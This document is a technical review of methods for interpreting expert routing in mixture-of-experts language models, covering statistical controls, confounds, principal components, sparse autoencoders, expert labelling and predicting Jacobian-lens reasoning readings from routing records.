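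Randomising the model's weights is another useful test. Randomising only the router and keeping the trained layers amounts to using a random projection, and tests whether the learned router matters. Randomising the whole model tests whether the words alone are enough to produce the separation, since even random layers pass on differences between words. In the BERT example, a probe on the random model predicted the sentiment of reviews better than chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also finds that comparing trained models with randomised ones removes some apparent discoveries and makes others much smaller.

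### Counting prompts and repeating the study

Tokens from one prompt are not independent observations. If each prompt has *m* tokens whose scores have a pairwise correlation of *r*, treating the tokens as independent underestimates the variance of the mean by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With 20 prompts of 500 tokens and *r* = 0.1, this factor is about 51, so the 10,000 tokens are equivalent to about 196 independent ones. A confidence interval that treats all 10,000 as independent is about seven times too narrow.

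A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly sampling from the data with replacement. Here it should draw whole prompts, or whole pairs or templates if these are the independent units. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trains each probe once on 450 prompts, then resamples a separate set of 2,474 prompts 1,000 times, keeping the number of prompts from each source fixed. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. This interval captures uncertainty from the test prompts only. Including uncertainty from the training prompts would require refitting the axis on resampled training data. If that data is split further, all copies of a prompt must stay on the same side of the split.

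Repeating a study with new seeds, datasets and models tests things that resampling the same data cannot. New random seeds change the splits and, if the model samples its answers, the answers too. A new dataset tests whether the original axis works unchanged on prompts that someone else wrote. In a new model, the expert numbers and hidden-state coordinates mean different things, so the axis's weights cannot carry over. The study has to refit the axis, with the procedure and relative depth fixed in advance. *Represented but misread* compares models at two-thirds of their depth, which avoids picking the best layer for each.

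### Confounds and paired designs

A confound is another property that differs between the groups. It can survive every random split, because it is as common in the test prompts as in the training prompts. Pairs can remove it:

| Confound | How it can create an axis | Paired design |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Longer texts have steadier averages and more late tokens | Give both members the same number of tokens |
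| Position | The scored words come later in one group | Put equally long, unrelated text before them in the other group |
| Token identity | The router reads particular words | Score the same tokens in both members, and keep the preceding token the same |
| Topic | One label occurs mostly with medicine or crime | Write both labels for every topic, such as opening one's own locked shed and opening a neighbour's |
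| Chat template | One group has different markers or a system prompt | Run both members in the same template, then repeat the pair in another |
| Language | One label occurs mostly in one language | Translate both members of every pair; for an axis between languages, compare translations of the same text |

Equal numbers of characters do not guarantee equal numbers of tokens, especially across languages, so lengths should be checked after tokenisation.

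Earlier work trained probes to tell whether a prompt came from a test of the model or from ordinary use. But test questions often have a rigid format, such as multiple choice, while ordinary requests are free-form, so a probe could be detecting the format instead. To separate the two properties, Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained such a probe on hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B, after matching the lengths of the two groups, and then rewrote ordinary requests in a test format. The probe labelled 94.5% of these rewritten requests as tests. Rewriting requests in a formal academic tone, without the test format, had almost no effect.

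Devbunova then trained the probe on all four combinations of purpose and format. Its error on reformatted requests fell to 7.2%, and it recognised all the free-form test prompts, compared with none before. However, those prompts all came from one collection of dialogues, so the probe could have learned to recognise that collection. A stronger test would use free-form prompts from a new source.

Inputs can also differ in other ways when the token is held fixed. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?*, compared expert use at the point where a model produces a particular marker. At Qwen's end-of-message marker, answers to the same problem had similar routing, and fewer than 5% of nearest neighbours belonged to a different problem. But they recorded the routing at the step that predicts the marker, when the router is processing the previous token, which can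 differ between problems. In gpt-oss, routing at the marker that opens the final answer distinguished low, medium and high reasoning effort almost perfectly. Higher effort usually means longer reasoning, so position could explain part of the difference.

### When held-out accuracy is not enough

An axis can pass a test on held-out examples and still be much narrower than its name suggests. *Test, then Route* (Thavarasa and Sukumar, 2026) provides a clear example, though it does not study expert routing. Thavarasa and Sukumar gave ordinary language models rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", and their "route" step is the model's choice of answer word.

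They looked for a small subspace of the hidden state that carries this choice. Their method learns directions along which copying one prompt's values into another prompt's hidden state switches the answer between "dog" and "cat". On held-out items with the same two words, the swap worked every time in all three models, even with a single direction. Alone, this result would suggest they had found a general mechanism for choosing between two answers.

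They then applied the same subspace to rules with the words "fox" and "owl". It changed the answer at most 1.3% of the time in Gemma-3-4B and never in the other two models, with at least 462 items per test. The original tests had only 32 held-out items, but a repeat in Gemma-3-4B with 100 items succeeded 98% to 99% of the time on the trained pair and at most 1.1% of the time on the new one. The subspace also worked almost perfectly when the rule was in Tamil or Chinese, as long as the answer words were still "dog" and "cat", so it generalised across languages but not to new answer words.

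A subspace trained on two word pairs at once worked perfectly on both pairs but still worked at most 1% of the time on "fox" and "owl". It worked up to 46% of the time on "flag" and "approve", which are close in meaning to one of the trained pairs, "block" and "allow". These results cover only particular subspaces in three models, so a transferable mechanism may exist elsewhere or in a form the method cannot find.

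For a routing axis, the equivalent test would keep the weights fixed and change the examples that define the label. An axis for harmful requests, fitted on requests about weapons and drugs, should also separate requests about fraud from ordinary questions about banking. If it doesn't, it may still help detect requests about weapons and drugs, but "harmfulness" is the wrong name for it.

### Artefacts and the controls that expose them

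| Artefact | Control | Result that counts against the axis |
|---|---|---|
| Axis fitted to noise | New prompts; refitting on shuffled labels | Accuracy near chance, or equal separation with shuffled labels |
| Lucky layer or expert | Whole search repeated on shuffled labels | The best shuffled result is often as good as the reported one |
| Large difference that survives any projection | Random subspaces of the same rank, applied to the same hidden states | *d′* falls within the range for random subspaces |
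| Router reads only high-variance directions | The same number of principal components | The components separate the groups equally well |
| Difference in vocabulary | Text-only classifier; prompts with misleading words | Text does equally well, and the axis follows the misleading words |
| Template or topic | Whole templates and topics held out; every label crossed with every topic and format | Separation disappears, or follows the format instead of the label |
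| Length, position or token identity | Pairs that match all three | Separation disappears within pairs |
| Tokens treated as independent | Bootstrap by prompt, pair or template | The interval for the gap includes zero |
| Axis tied to its training examples | Same weights on new examples of the label | Accuracy near chance on the new examples |
| Result peculiar to one sample or model | New seeds and datasets; same procedure in other models | The gap vanishes or changes sign |

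## Finding axes without labels

A labelled search can only find distinctions that a researcher already suspected. With unsupervised methods, researchers find structure first and interpret it afterwards. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a router's logits vary most. Sparse autoencoders split the hidden state into many small features, which researchers can connect to individual experts.

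### Principal components of the logits

Principal component analysis (PCA) of one router's logits has five steps:

1. Run a large sample of text through the model and record every token's logits at one layer.
2. Centre each token's logits over the experts.
3. Subtract each expert's average centred logit over all tokens.
4. Compute the covariance matrix *C*, which has *E* rows and *E* columns and shows how each pair of logits varies together.
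5. Find the eigenvectors of *C*. The first is the direction with the largest variance, the second has the largest variance among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on.

Each eigenvector with non-zero variance is a list of *E* weights that add up to zero, so it is a routing axis in logit space. A researcher interprets an axis by reading the tokens that score highest and lowest on it. The sign of each axis is arbitrary.

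These axes differ from the singular vectors of the router's weights. If *S* is the covariance of the hidden states, then

*C* = *W̃SW̃*ᵀ

If hidden states varied equally in every direction, the principal components would be the left singular vectors of *W̃*. Otherwise, both the order and the directions can change. Suppose a router has singular values of 2 and 1, and the hidden states have variance 1 along each of the two matching directions, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. The first principal component is then about 17 degrees from the first left singular vector. The singular vectors can be computed without data, but the principal components depend on the text sampled and can change if someone adds code to it.

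This recipe applies textbook statistics to a router and is not an established method in the routing literature, though published studies have applied PCA to related quantities. Avinash applied it to the usage vectors of whole prompts in OLMoE. Code, mathematics, story and factual prompts formed visible clusters, with stories clearly separate and code next to mathematics, though Avinash notes that the plot does not prove the categories are separable. *Mixture-of-Experts as Soft Clustering* (2026) ran a weighted PCA for each expert in a three-layer model. About three components covered 90% of the variance for each expert, compared with about 20 for an ordinary feed-forward layer. These components describe variation within each expert, not an axis between experts.

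Plots of the first two components can also leave out most of what determines the choice of experts. Labzin and colleagues varied the number of control dimensions they kept when carrying OLMoE's routing states from one layer to the next. Keeping two dimensions recovered 32% of the selected experts, while keeping all 63 recovered 70%.

### What the leading component may reflect

PCA ranks directions by variance, which depends on how common a distinction is as well as how large. If a fraction *π* of tokens belongs to one group, and the group means differ by Δ along an axis, the difference contributes *π*(1 − *π*)Δ² to the variance. For example, if punctuation makes up 15% of tokens and its mean lies 4 units from the mean of the rest, the difference contributes 0.15 × 0.85 × 16 = 2.04. A distinction of the same size that involves 1% of tokens contributes 0.16, so PCA would rank it far lower even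 if it mattered more to the researcher.

Frequent tokens shape routing. *Self-Routing* (2026), which uses designated hidden-state coordinates as the routing scores, listed the tokens that each expert received most often in about 4.5 million tokens of web text. From the middle layers onwards, many lists consisted of punctuation, function words or numbers. Such lists favour common tokens by design, but PCA also favours them.

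Token position is another candidate axis. Bershatsky (2025), in *On the Spatial Structure of Mixture-of-Experts in Transformers*, reports preliminary evidence that routers use a token's position as well as its meaning. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) calls routing "genuinely semantic", not positional, because the word "bank" went to largely different experts in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank". The overlap between experts was 14% at the first two steps and 33% at the third. Because "bank" is the third word in both phrases, the example shows that context matters but doesn't test the effect of position.

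Without step 3, the first component may also mostly reflect expert load, meaning which experts are used heavily whatever the token. In usage records, heavily used experts dominate the components because their records vary more. A 0-or-1 selection record has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*) for an expert that runs on a fraction *p* of tokens, which is 0.25 for an expert that runs half the time and about 0.01 for one that runs 1% of the time. Standardising each expert's record corrects this but amplifies the noise in rarely used experts.

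A researcher can check for these effects by correlating the component's scores with token frequency and position. Subtracting the average logits for each token type and repeating the analysis shows whether anything remains beyond token identity. Running the analysis separately on two halves of the text shows whether the component is stable. PCA does not use labels, so it cannot overfit to them. But searching 50 components for one that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones does use labels, so a permutation test has to repeat the search with each shuffled set of labels.

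### Sparse autoencoders

Principal components are always perpendicular, so there can't be more of them than dimensions. A model may represent many more properties than that by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. This is called superposition, and it works as long as few of the properties are present at once. A sparse autoencoder is a small network meant to recover these properties, called features, from the model's internal vectors.

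It has two parts. The encoder turns a vector *x* into a long list of feature activations *z*, most of which are zero, and the decoder rebuilds *x* from them:

*z* = TopK(*W*enc(*x* − *b*pre) + *b*enc)

*x̂* = *W*dec*z* + *b*pre

TopK keeps the *s* largest activations and sets the rest to zero, and the two *b* terms are learned constants. Each column of *W*dec is one feature's direction, *d*f. Training minimises the squared distance between *x* and *x̂*, without labels. Because only a few features can be active at a time, training favours directions that recur across many texts. Researchers then read the texts on which a feature is most active to work out what it represents.

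In *RouterInterp* (ICML 2026), Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde used such features to explain routing in two models. For OLMoE, they trained autoencoders with 32,768 features, 32 of them active per token. For gpt-oss-20b, they used public autoencoders with 131,072 features, 64 or 128 of them active per token.

The link to routing follows from the router's linearity. If the autoencoder reconstructs the router's input exactly, expert *i*'s logit is

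*g*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ·*b*pre + Σ *z*f (*w*ᵢ·*d*f)

where *w*ᵢ is the expert's row in the router. Every active feature therefore adds to or subtracts from the logit. Lasy and colleagues conjecture that each router row is a linear combination of feature directions. In itself this is a weak claim, because 131,072 directions in a 2,880-dimensional space will almost certainly span it, and then any vector is a combination of them. The conjecture only becomes informative if a modest number of understandable features accounts for most of an expert's routing.

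The formula is also only approximate for these models. The autoencoders read the model's running state before the layer's attention step, and attention and normalisation change that state before it reaches the router.

### Selecting features for an expert

To measure how much a feature helps to select expert *i*, Lasy and colleagues use the gap between the expert's logit and the logit it has to beat, which is the *k*-th highest among the other experts. A positive gap means that the router selects expert *i*. They multiply the feature's activation by the effect of a small step along its direction:

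*c*if = *z*f *d*f·∇*m*ᵢ

Here *m*ᵢ is the gap and ∇*m*ᵢ is its gradient. The gradient with respect to the router's input is *w*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ, where *j* is the expert that sets the threshold. The score is therefore the feature's contribution to the routing axis "expert *i* minus expert *j*", although *j* changes from token to token.

Suppose the toy router with *k* = 1 receives the token (3, 1, 5), whose three features point along the coordinates with activations 3, 1 and 5. Expert 1 has a logit of 6 and its closest rival, expert 3, has 4. The gradient of the gap between them is (2, 0, 0) − (1, 1, 0) = (1, −1, 0), so the features contribute 3, −1 and 0, which add up to the gap of 2. Removing the first feature should therefore lower the gap by 3, to −1. But the logits become 0, 2 and 1, so expert 2 becomes the closest rival and the gap is −2. Lasy and colleagues acknowledge that their score ignores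 such changes of rival.

They score each feature by averaging its positive contributions over tokens that the router sends to the expert and subtracting the average over all other tokens. A feature with the same average in both groups scores zero. They then assign each feature to at most one expert and keep the top 45 per expert. With few features, this ranking predicted routing better than two simpler rankings, one by difference in average activation and the other by cosine similarity between *d*f and *w*ᵢ. With many features, all three performed about equally well.

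The paper also compares features with other ways of describing a token. For each expert, a logistic classifier predicted whether the router would select it, using the same number of non-zero inputs for all three hidden-state methods. The values are macro-F1, averaged over experts:

| Information given to the classifier | OLMoE, layer 11 | gpt-oss-20b, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Current token | 0.564 | 0.296 |
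| Current and previous token | 0.633 | 0.356 |
| Largest hidden-state coordinates | 0.666 | 0.586 |
| Largest principal components | 0.680 | 0.536 |
| Autoencoder features | 0.740 | 0.730 |

(The first two rows use frequency tables instead of a classifier.) The comparison puts PCA at a disadvantage, because keeping only the largest few components per token discards information that the full set would retain, whereas an autoencoder is trained with this restriction. The comparison still shows that autoencoder features give a better short description of the token.

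In gpt-oss-20b, features did best at four of the five layers tested. At layer 16, where the autoencoder left 19% of the variance unexplained, features scored 0.439 and the largest coordinates scored 0.559. Lasy and colleagues attribute this to poor reconstruction, but the evidence across layers is weak, since layer 4 had the best reconstruction and the second-lowest score.

### Explaining an expert in words

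For each selected feature, Lasy and colleagues collected two sets of text passages in which the feature is active. The router selects the expert in the first set but not in the second, whose passages are called hard negatives. Without hard negatives, a description of the passages might explain only when the feature is active, not when the router selects the expert. A feature for opening brackets, for instance, could help to select an expert only when the bracket follows a function name in code.

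Claude Sonnet 5 received the passages, grouped by feature, and wrote one description of when the expert runs. Its description of one expert at layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b covers words for injuries, code and scientific notation, the endings of brand names, and electronic components such as resistors.

A second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then tested each description on 100 new passages. The router had selected the expert for at least one token in 15 of them (the positive passages) and for none in the other 85 (the negative passages). The tokens sent to the expert were highlighted in the positive passages, and random tokens were highlighted in the negative ones. Luna rated how well the highlighted tokens fitted the description from 0 to 4, and a rating of 2 or more counted as a yes. The description's score is F1, which combines precision (the share of yes answers that are right) with recall (the share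 of positive passages that got a yes).

One baseline lists the 100 tokens that each expert receives most often. Another, introduced in *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026), describes an expert from passages where its output is largest.

| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer yes | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| List of frequent tokens | 0.299 | 0.342 |
| Herbst and colleagues | 0.383 | 0.305 |
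| RouterInterp | 0.492 | 0.602 |

The gain over token lists in gpt-oss-20b is about 65%, but the conference abstract for *RouterInterp* gives 57%. The fairest comparison is with a language model that described experts from the passages they processed, without features. That method scored 0.417 in gpt-oss-20b, so the features added only 0.08. RouterInterp still describes routing only partially, since its precision there was 0.47 and more than half of the passages it flagged were false positives.

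The test may also be easier than it appears. Hard negatives were used to write the descriptions, but the negatives in the test are passages in which the expert never runs. If an expert had a 12.5% chance of running on each token, independently of the others, only 1.4% of 32-token passages would never trigger it. The negative passages may therefore be unusual texts that the scorer can recognise by topic, without judging the highlighted tokens. Two human raters repeated the scorer's task on 150 examples, agreeing with each other 81% of the time and with the scorer 86% of the time. This supports using a language model as the judge but does not address the choice of passages.

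### Superposed specialisation

Lasy and colleagues use their results to argue for the superposed specialisation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, an expert handles many fine-grained, largely unrelated features, such as injuries and resistors, rather than one coherent domain, such as medicine.

They give two reasons to expect this. First, features that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference. Second, when the balancing span covers only a few topics, balancing separates related tokens, an effect Falke and colleagues studied. The second reason looks weaker for OLMoE, whose training batches held 4 million tokens and so could cover many topics.

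For their main test, they took each expert's top 20 features, wrote a description of each, and sorted all the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. A single-domain expert should have all its features in one cluster. On average, an expert's features spanned 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, at the deepest layer tested in each model. Twenty features chosen at random would span about 16.6, so an expert's features are somewhat related in theme but far from sharing a single one.

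One cluster out of 50 is a very strict standard for a coherent domain, though. Medicine could reasonably cover several clusters, including anatomy, diseases and procedures. The figure of 16.6 also assumes that the clusters are equally large. If five clusters held half of all the features, it would fall to about 13.4. Assigning each feature to only one expert may add to the apparent variety, because related features that support two experts can be split between them. Shuffling the selected features among experts would give a better baseline.

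A second test used about 10 million tokens from 16 sources, including research papers, legal documents and code. In gpt-oss-20b, most experts received tokens from each source roughly in proportion to that source's share of the total, although a few strongly favoured one source. This is evidence against experts being dedicated to whole sources, but a domain could also span parts of several sources.

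If the hypothesis is right, an axis such as "expert A minus expert B" rarely has a single meaning. Suppose that words for injuries and words for electronic components each raise expert A's logit by 2 and do not affect expert B's. An increase of 2 on the axis could come from either. In a study that uses only medical texts, the axis would appear to measure injuries, but a radio repair manual would also score high on it. A narrow set of prompts can make an axis look much more specific than it is, and running it on ordinary text shows what else it responds to.

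Such overlaps are unavoidable because the autoencoder has 131,072 features, while the gpt-oss-20b router's control subspace has only 31 dimensions. Many features must affect the logits in similar ways. Combining more experts can help separate features that affect other experts' logits differently. If electronic components also raise expert C's logit by 2 and injuries do not, the axis "A minus C" responds to injuries but not to components. Lasy and colleagues also suggest interpreting sets of experts or whole expert paths, which Ye and colleagues found to group tokens by function more clearly than single experts do.

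The hypothesis is compatible with findings that particular experts respond to a language or affect refusals. An expert may run more often on Spanish text than on other text, even if Spanish is only a small part of the text it processes.

### Can experts be interpreted directly?

Herbst and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that experts are coherent enough to describe directly, without a sparse autoencoder, as specialists in narrow tasks such as closing brackets in LaTeX. They support this with four measurements, most of which concern what experts compute rather than when the router selects them.

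They first looked at individual neurons inside the experts. Across 12 models and 58 concepts, they trained classifiers to recognise a concept from 1 to 64 neurons. In mixture-of-experts models, a single neuron often did nearly as well as 64, while ordinary models usually needed more. OLMoE also beat an ordinary model with about seven times as many active parameters, so extra computation does not explain the result. However, the method keeps the best expert and layer for each concept, which gives mixture-of-experts models more candidates, and it tests each expert only on tokens the router sent there. Neurons that each track one concept are compatible with superposed specialisation, since one expert could have separate neurons for injuries and resistors.

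The second measurement is the labelling method in the table above. It ranks passages by the length of the expert's output vector multiplied by its gate weight, because a selected expert might contribute almost nothing. Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrote a one-sentence label from the top 20 passages and the words that the expert's output promoted. It then judged 10 passages where the expert was active and 10 where other experts were. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8.

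This is much higher than the 0.305 and 0.383 that Lasy and colleagues found for the same method, partly because F1 depends on the share of positive passages in the test. A scorer that correctly classifies 80% of positive passages and 80% of negative ones has an F1 of 0.8 with 10 of each, but only 0.55 with 15 positives and 85 negatives. The rest of the gap probably comes from stricter scoring and the choice of passages. Herbst and colleagues tested labels on passages where the expert contributed strongly, while Lasy and colleagues included any passage where the expert ran. In OLMoE, 19% of the labels were so narrow that they scored zero on Lasy and colleagues' test. A label can therefore describe an expert's strongest effects well and still miss most of the tokens the expert receives. The broader test is more relevant to a routing axis, which depends on the router's choices.

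For the third measurement, Herbst and colleagues wrote sentences in which, based on its label, an expert should run and promote a particular word. They tested 30 OLMoE experts with 20 sentences each. In most cases, the expert was among the eight that contributed most to the word. But OLMoE selects exactly eight experts per token, so this may only mean that the router selected it. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time, slightly less than the 87.5% expected from even routing. The test supports using the labels to predict routing, but "causal" is too strong a description of it, because they did not change anything in the model.

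Finally, Herbst and colleagues compared the tokens each expert received with the average for its layer, because function words would otherwise dominate every expert's profile. They did the same for the words each expert promoted. In OLMoE's late layers, the promoted words differed much more from the average when sorted into 5,000 narrow groups than into 10 broad ones. They take this as evidence that experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than broad domains. Part of the gap is automatic, because merging groups can never increase this measure of difference.

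### Building readable routers and dictionaries

Some researchers change the router to make its rows easier to read. In *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) give each expert a learned vector, called an anchor, and score the expert by the cosine similarity between its anchor and the hidden state, times a learned constant. In small models with 256 experts per layer, perplexity was 12.57, compared with 12.45 for a linear router, and the experts were about equally specialised. A different training schedule reversed the order, with 12.52 for cosine and 12.57 for linear routing. They say the benefit is that each routing choice can be traced to a similarity score. But a linear router's rows can also be compared with tokens, and anchors still need interpreting. In one example, "received" went mainly to an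 expert whose most common tokens included "Dr", "considered" and "season". Three language models classified 44–54% of experts as specialising in syntax, such as punctuation and suffixes, with either kind of router. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* proposes that such routers make a model easier to steer, which is a separate question.

Others keep the trained router and use its choices to organise the features. Bistras and Johnson (2026), in *The Router Already Knows*, gave each of the 128 experts at one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B its own dictionary of 512 features, available only when the router selects that expert. These dictionaries explained 0.518 of the variance in the experts' outputs, compared with 0.387 when the pairing of experts and dictionaries was shuffled for every text, and 0.481 for a design with equally many features organised by routing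 rank. Some of the advantage comes from the architecture, since each expert's outputs occupy at most 704 of 2,816 dimensions, so knowing the expert narrows the range of possible outputs. Bistras and Johnson did not measure how much of the advantage this explains, or test whether the features are interpretable. If they are, separate dictionaries would test superposed specialisation more directly, because researchers could count the unrelated features within each expert without first dividing a shared set between experts.

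## Reading named reasoning concepts from routing records

*Beyond the Trace* starts with directions that already have names, rather than finding routing axes first and interpreting them afterward. It defines 64 directions in a model's hidden states, each tied to a family of related words such as "caution" or "constraint", and then fits an axis in usage space to predict the score for each direction. The paper calls the scores from hidden states J64 and the scores predicted from routing R64. The names come from the Jacobian lens, so any error in the lens carries over to the routing axes.

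### The Jacobian lens

The lens estimates which words a hidden state makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. This one describes how a small change to the model's running state at layer ℓ and token *t* changes the final layer's state at the same token or a later one, *t*′. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, averaged these matrices over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

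*J*ℓ = average of ∂*h*final,*t*′ / ∂*h*ℓ,*t*

Multiplying a hidden state by *J*ℓ, normalising the result and applying the model's output matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, so each token has its own direction in hidden-state space. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "soccer" scored highly just before the model answered "Soccer". Swapping the "soccer" component of the hidden states for "rugby" changed the answer to "Rugby", so the directions affect the output in this model.

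Averaging hides effects that depend on context. If a direction makes "rugby" more likely in one text and less likely by the same amount in another, its average effect is zero. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average can differ greatly from every matrix it averages, and that the lens favours directions whose effects are large and consistent across later tokens and contexts. A concept that the model uses differently from one problem to the next may therefore score low.

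The choice of layer also affects what the lens picks up. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, treat the lens as a linear prediction of the model's average future state and find that its errors are largest in early layers. In later layers, more of the measured effect falls on the current token's own output, so the lens increasingly picks up the next word instead of a concept held for later use. *Beyond the Trace* reads gpt-oss-20b at layer 20 of 24, which avoids the large early-layer errors but makes the lens more likely to pick up the next word.

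Replications have had mixed results. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that, at all 11 layers tested, the lens ranked correct answers lower than a simpler method without the Jacobian did. *Francisco Ferreira da Silva's Shortform* notes that many of the key results do replicate in Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* predicts that the lens will be useful for generating hypotheses but will produce many false positives.

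### How J64 is built and named

For gpt-oss-20b, the construction has five steps:

1. Take the lens direction of every ordinary token at layer 20 and scale it to length 1.
2. Sample 400 hidden states from 48 runs on 24 competition mathematics problems. (A run is one sampled answer, including its reasoning.)
3. Approximate each state as a sum of 25 token directions with non-negative weights, and keep the 512 tokens with the most total weight.
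4. Go through these tokens from the heaviest down. Add a token to an existing group if its cosine similarity with the group's representative exceeds 0.7, and otherwise start a new group. Keep the first 64 groups.
5. Average the directions in each group, weighted by step 3, and scale the result to length 1.

For gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B-A3B, step 3 instead counts how often each token's lens score is among the 20 highest. No step uses labels for correctness, effort or difficulty.

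The 64 axes overlap, so J64 does not simply take the dot product of each axis with the hidden state. It uses the pseudoinverse of the matrix *A*, whose columns are the axes:

J64(*h*) = *A*⁺(*h* − *μ*)

Here *μ* is the average state on four neutral sentences. Suppose there are only two axes, (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87), 60 degrees apart. A state that lies exactly on the first axis has dot products of 1 and 0.5 with the two axes, but the pseudoinverse gives it readings of 1 and 0. This removes double counting, but it also makes a reading for "caution" depend on which other 63 axes are in the set.

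The team names the axes last, and the names do not affect any scores. Each axis gets its name from the tokens whose directions lie nearest to it. For 16 axes, the reading rises sharply where those words appear in the text. Another 19 have a coherent set of neighbouring words, but the model rarely writes them. The team renamed three axes whose readings did not fit the obvious name, and treats the remaining 26 as markers of the kind of text, such as digits or a foreign script. An audit rated 51 of the 64 axes "highly readable", but only 38 axes have names that are not markers, so at least 13 of the 51 are markers and do not name a reasoning concept.

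Single words can be misleading even for the other axes. Two axes have "intersection" as their main word, but one is associated with correct answers and the other with incorrect ones. On most axes, the tokens nearest the negative end form no recognisable group. A low reading for caution therefore does not imply recklessness, even though a high reading may be meaningful.

*Beyond the Trace* argues that the readings do more than reflect the words in the text. Where an axis is more than two standard deviations above its mean, 99.6% of positions have none of its words within eight tokens. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the words appear at most 0.7 times per 1,000 tokens, so about 99% of randomly chosen positions would also have none nearby. The stronger result is that a word from an axis's own family raises its reading by 1.3 standard deviations on average, while words from other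 families leave it almost unchanged. This supports the axes' names where the words occur but cannot confirm them where the words are absent.

### Predicting the readings from expert usage

R64 uses the gate weights at three layers, which are 12, 16 and 20 in gpt-oss-20b. For each expert, it adds up the gate weights over a run and divides by the number of tokens. With 32 experts per layer, this gives 96 numbers. R64 also includes each layer's average gate entropy, which measures how evenly the selected experts share the weight, bringing the total to 99. For models with 128 experts per layer, the total is 387.

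Ridge regression then finds the matrix *B* that minimises

Σ‖*y* − *Bx*‖² + *λ*‖*B*‖²

where *x* is a run's standardised routing numbers, *y* its 64 average J64 readings (both measured from their means) and *λ* = 50. The fit uses no correctness labels, and the test questions are always different from the training questions.

Across eight combinations of model and setting, the median correlation between predicted and actual readings was 0.69 to 0.86, and between 28 and 59 of the 64 axes exceeded 0.7. Shuffling the routing records among runs reduced the correlation to about zero. Predictions from a single token's routing reached 0.42 to 0.48. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variance explained, 48% to 75% for whole runs and about 18% to 23% for single tokens. R64 is therefore much less reliable for single tokens than when averaged over a run.

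Routers and J64 both read the same model's hidden states, so some correlation between them is unsurprising. The shuffled control does not rule out this shared input as the source of the correlation. Random projections of the hidden states would test this, but the reported controls do not include them.

R64 is easier to compute in practice because the team's text-generation software records expert choices but not hidden states. Computing J64 therefore requires running the finished text through the model again. If hidden states can be read during generation, J64 adds only 0.09 milliseconds to the 38.4 that each token takes, about as much as recording the gate weights does.

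### How much is left after the words are removed

Routing could predict J64 only because both reflect the words in a run, its length or the question. To test this, the team predicted J64 from each run's word counts (compressed to 300 principal components) and its length, then subtracted these predictions. Routing explained 8.2% of the remaining variance in held-out questions at gpt-oss-20b's low effort setting and 8.5% at medium.

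They then swapped routing records between runs on the same question. The share fell to 1.5% and 1.1%, so most of what routing adds is specific to the individual run rather than to the question. Length and overall word use, as measured in the regression, can't account for it either.

Word order could still explain some of the remainder, because it can change routing without changing word counts. The remainder is also small, since explaining 8% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.29. Most of R64's fidelity seems to come from information also present in word counts and length. But a model's reasoning state influences the words it writes, so removing everything the words predict may also remove part of that state.

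### Posture and strain

Adding and subtracting J64 readings gives further axes. *Beyond the Trace* defines two, after standardising each reading. Posture is the average of three axes related to splitting a problem into cases, minus the average of six related to arithmetic. Strain is an axis for perceiving a problem minus one for its constraints and requirements. The results below are for gpt-oss-20b and come from hidden states, not from routing:

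| Measure | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average posture, in standard deviations | −0.51 | −0.02 | +0.53 |
| Correlation of strain with difficulty | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| The same, on 60 held-out problems | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Correlation of strain with correctness | −0.35 | −0.28 | −0.32 |

Posture follows the effort setting but does not distinguish correct from incorrect runs on the same problem. Strain barely changes with effort, averaging within 0.04 standard deviations of zero at every setting. So the two contrasts separate how much reasoning the user requested from how hard the problem is. However, higher effort also makes runs longer, so posture may partly reflect what long runs contain.

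The held-out figures for strain are more reliable, because the team used the other 60 problems to choose this pair from the 2,016 possible pairs of 64 axes. Difficulty is the share of runs that failed, so the correlation with correctness may only show that hard problems have both more strain and more failures. The name "strain" also implies more than the measurement supports, since strain can rise because the second axis falls, and a low reading on an axis may have no clear meaning.

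R64 is linear, so scaling two axes' readings to the same spread and subtracting one axis's routing weights from the other's would turn strain into a routing axis. Its accuracy could differ from the median because errors in the two predictions can add up or cancel.

### Eight groups of experts

The team also looked for groups of experts without using J64. They applied non-negative matrix factorisation to gpt-oss-20b's usage records at layer 20, which approximates each token's expert usage as a sum of eight fixed patterns, called modules, with no negative weights. They then matched each module to the J64 axis with which it correlated most strongly, positively or negatively:

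| Tokens most typical of the module | Matched axis | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Algebraic symbols, such as θ | Symbol | +0.48 |
| "But", "Now", "Wait", "Alternatively" | Drift | +0.59 |
| "letters", "path", "solutions", "blocks" | Alternation | −0.45 |
| Inequality signs and fractions | Numeral | +0.33 |
| "The", "find", "using", "use" | Named object | +0.45 |
| Word fragments such as "bis" and "quadr" | Difficulty | −0.21 |
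| "≈" and round numbers | Named object | −0.30 |
| "We", "might", "will", "cannot" | Optionality | +0.38 |

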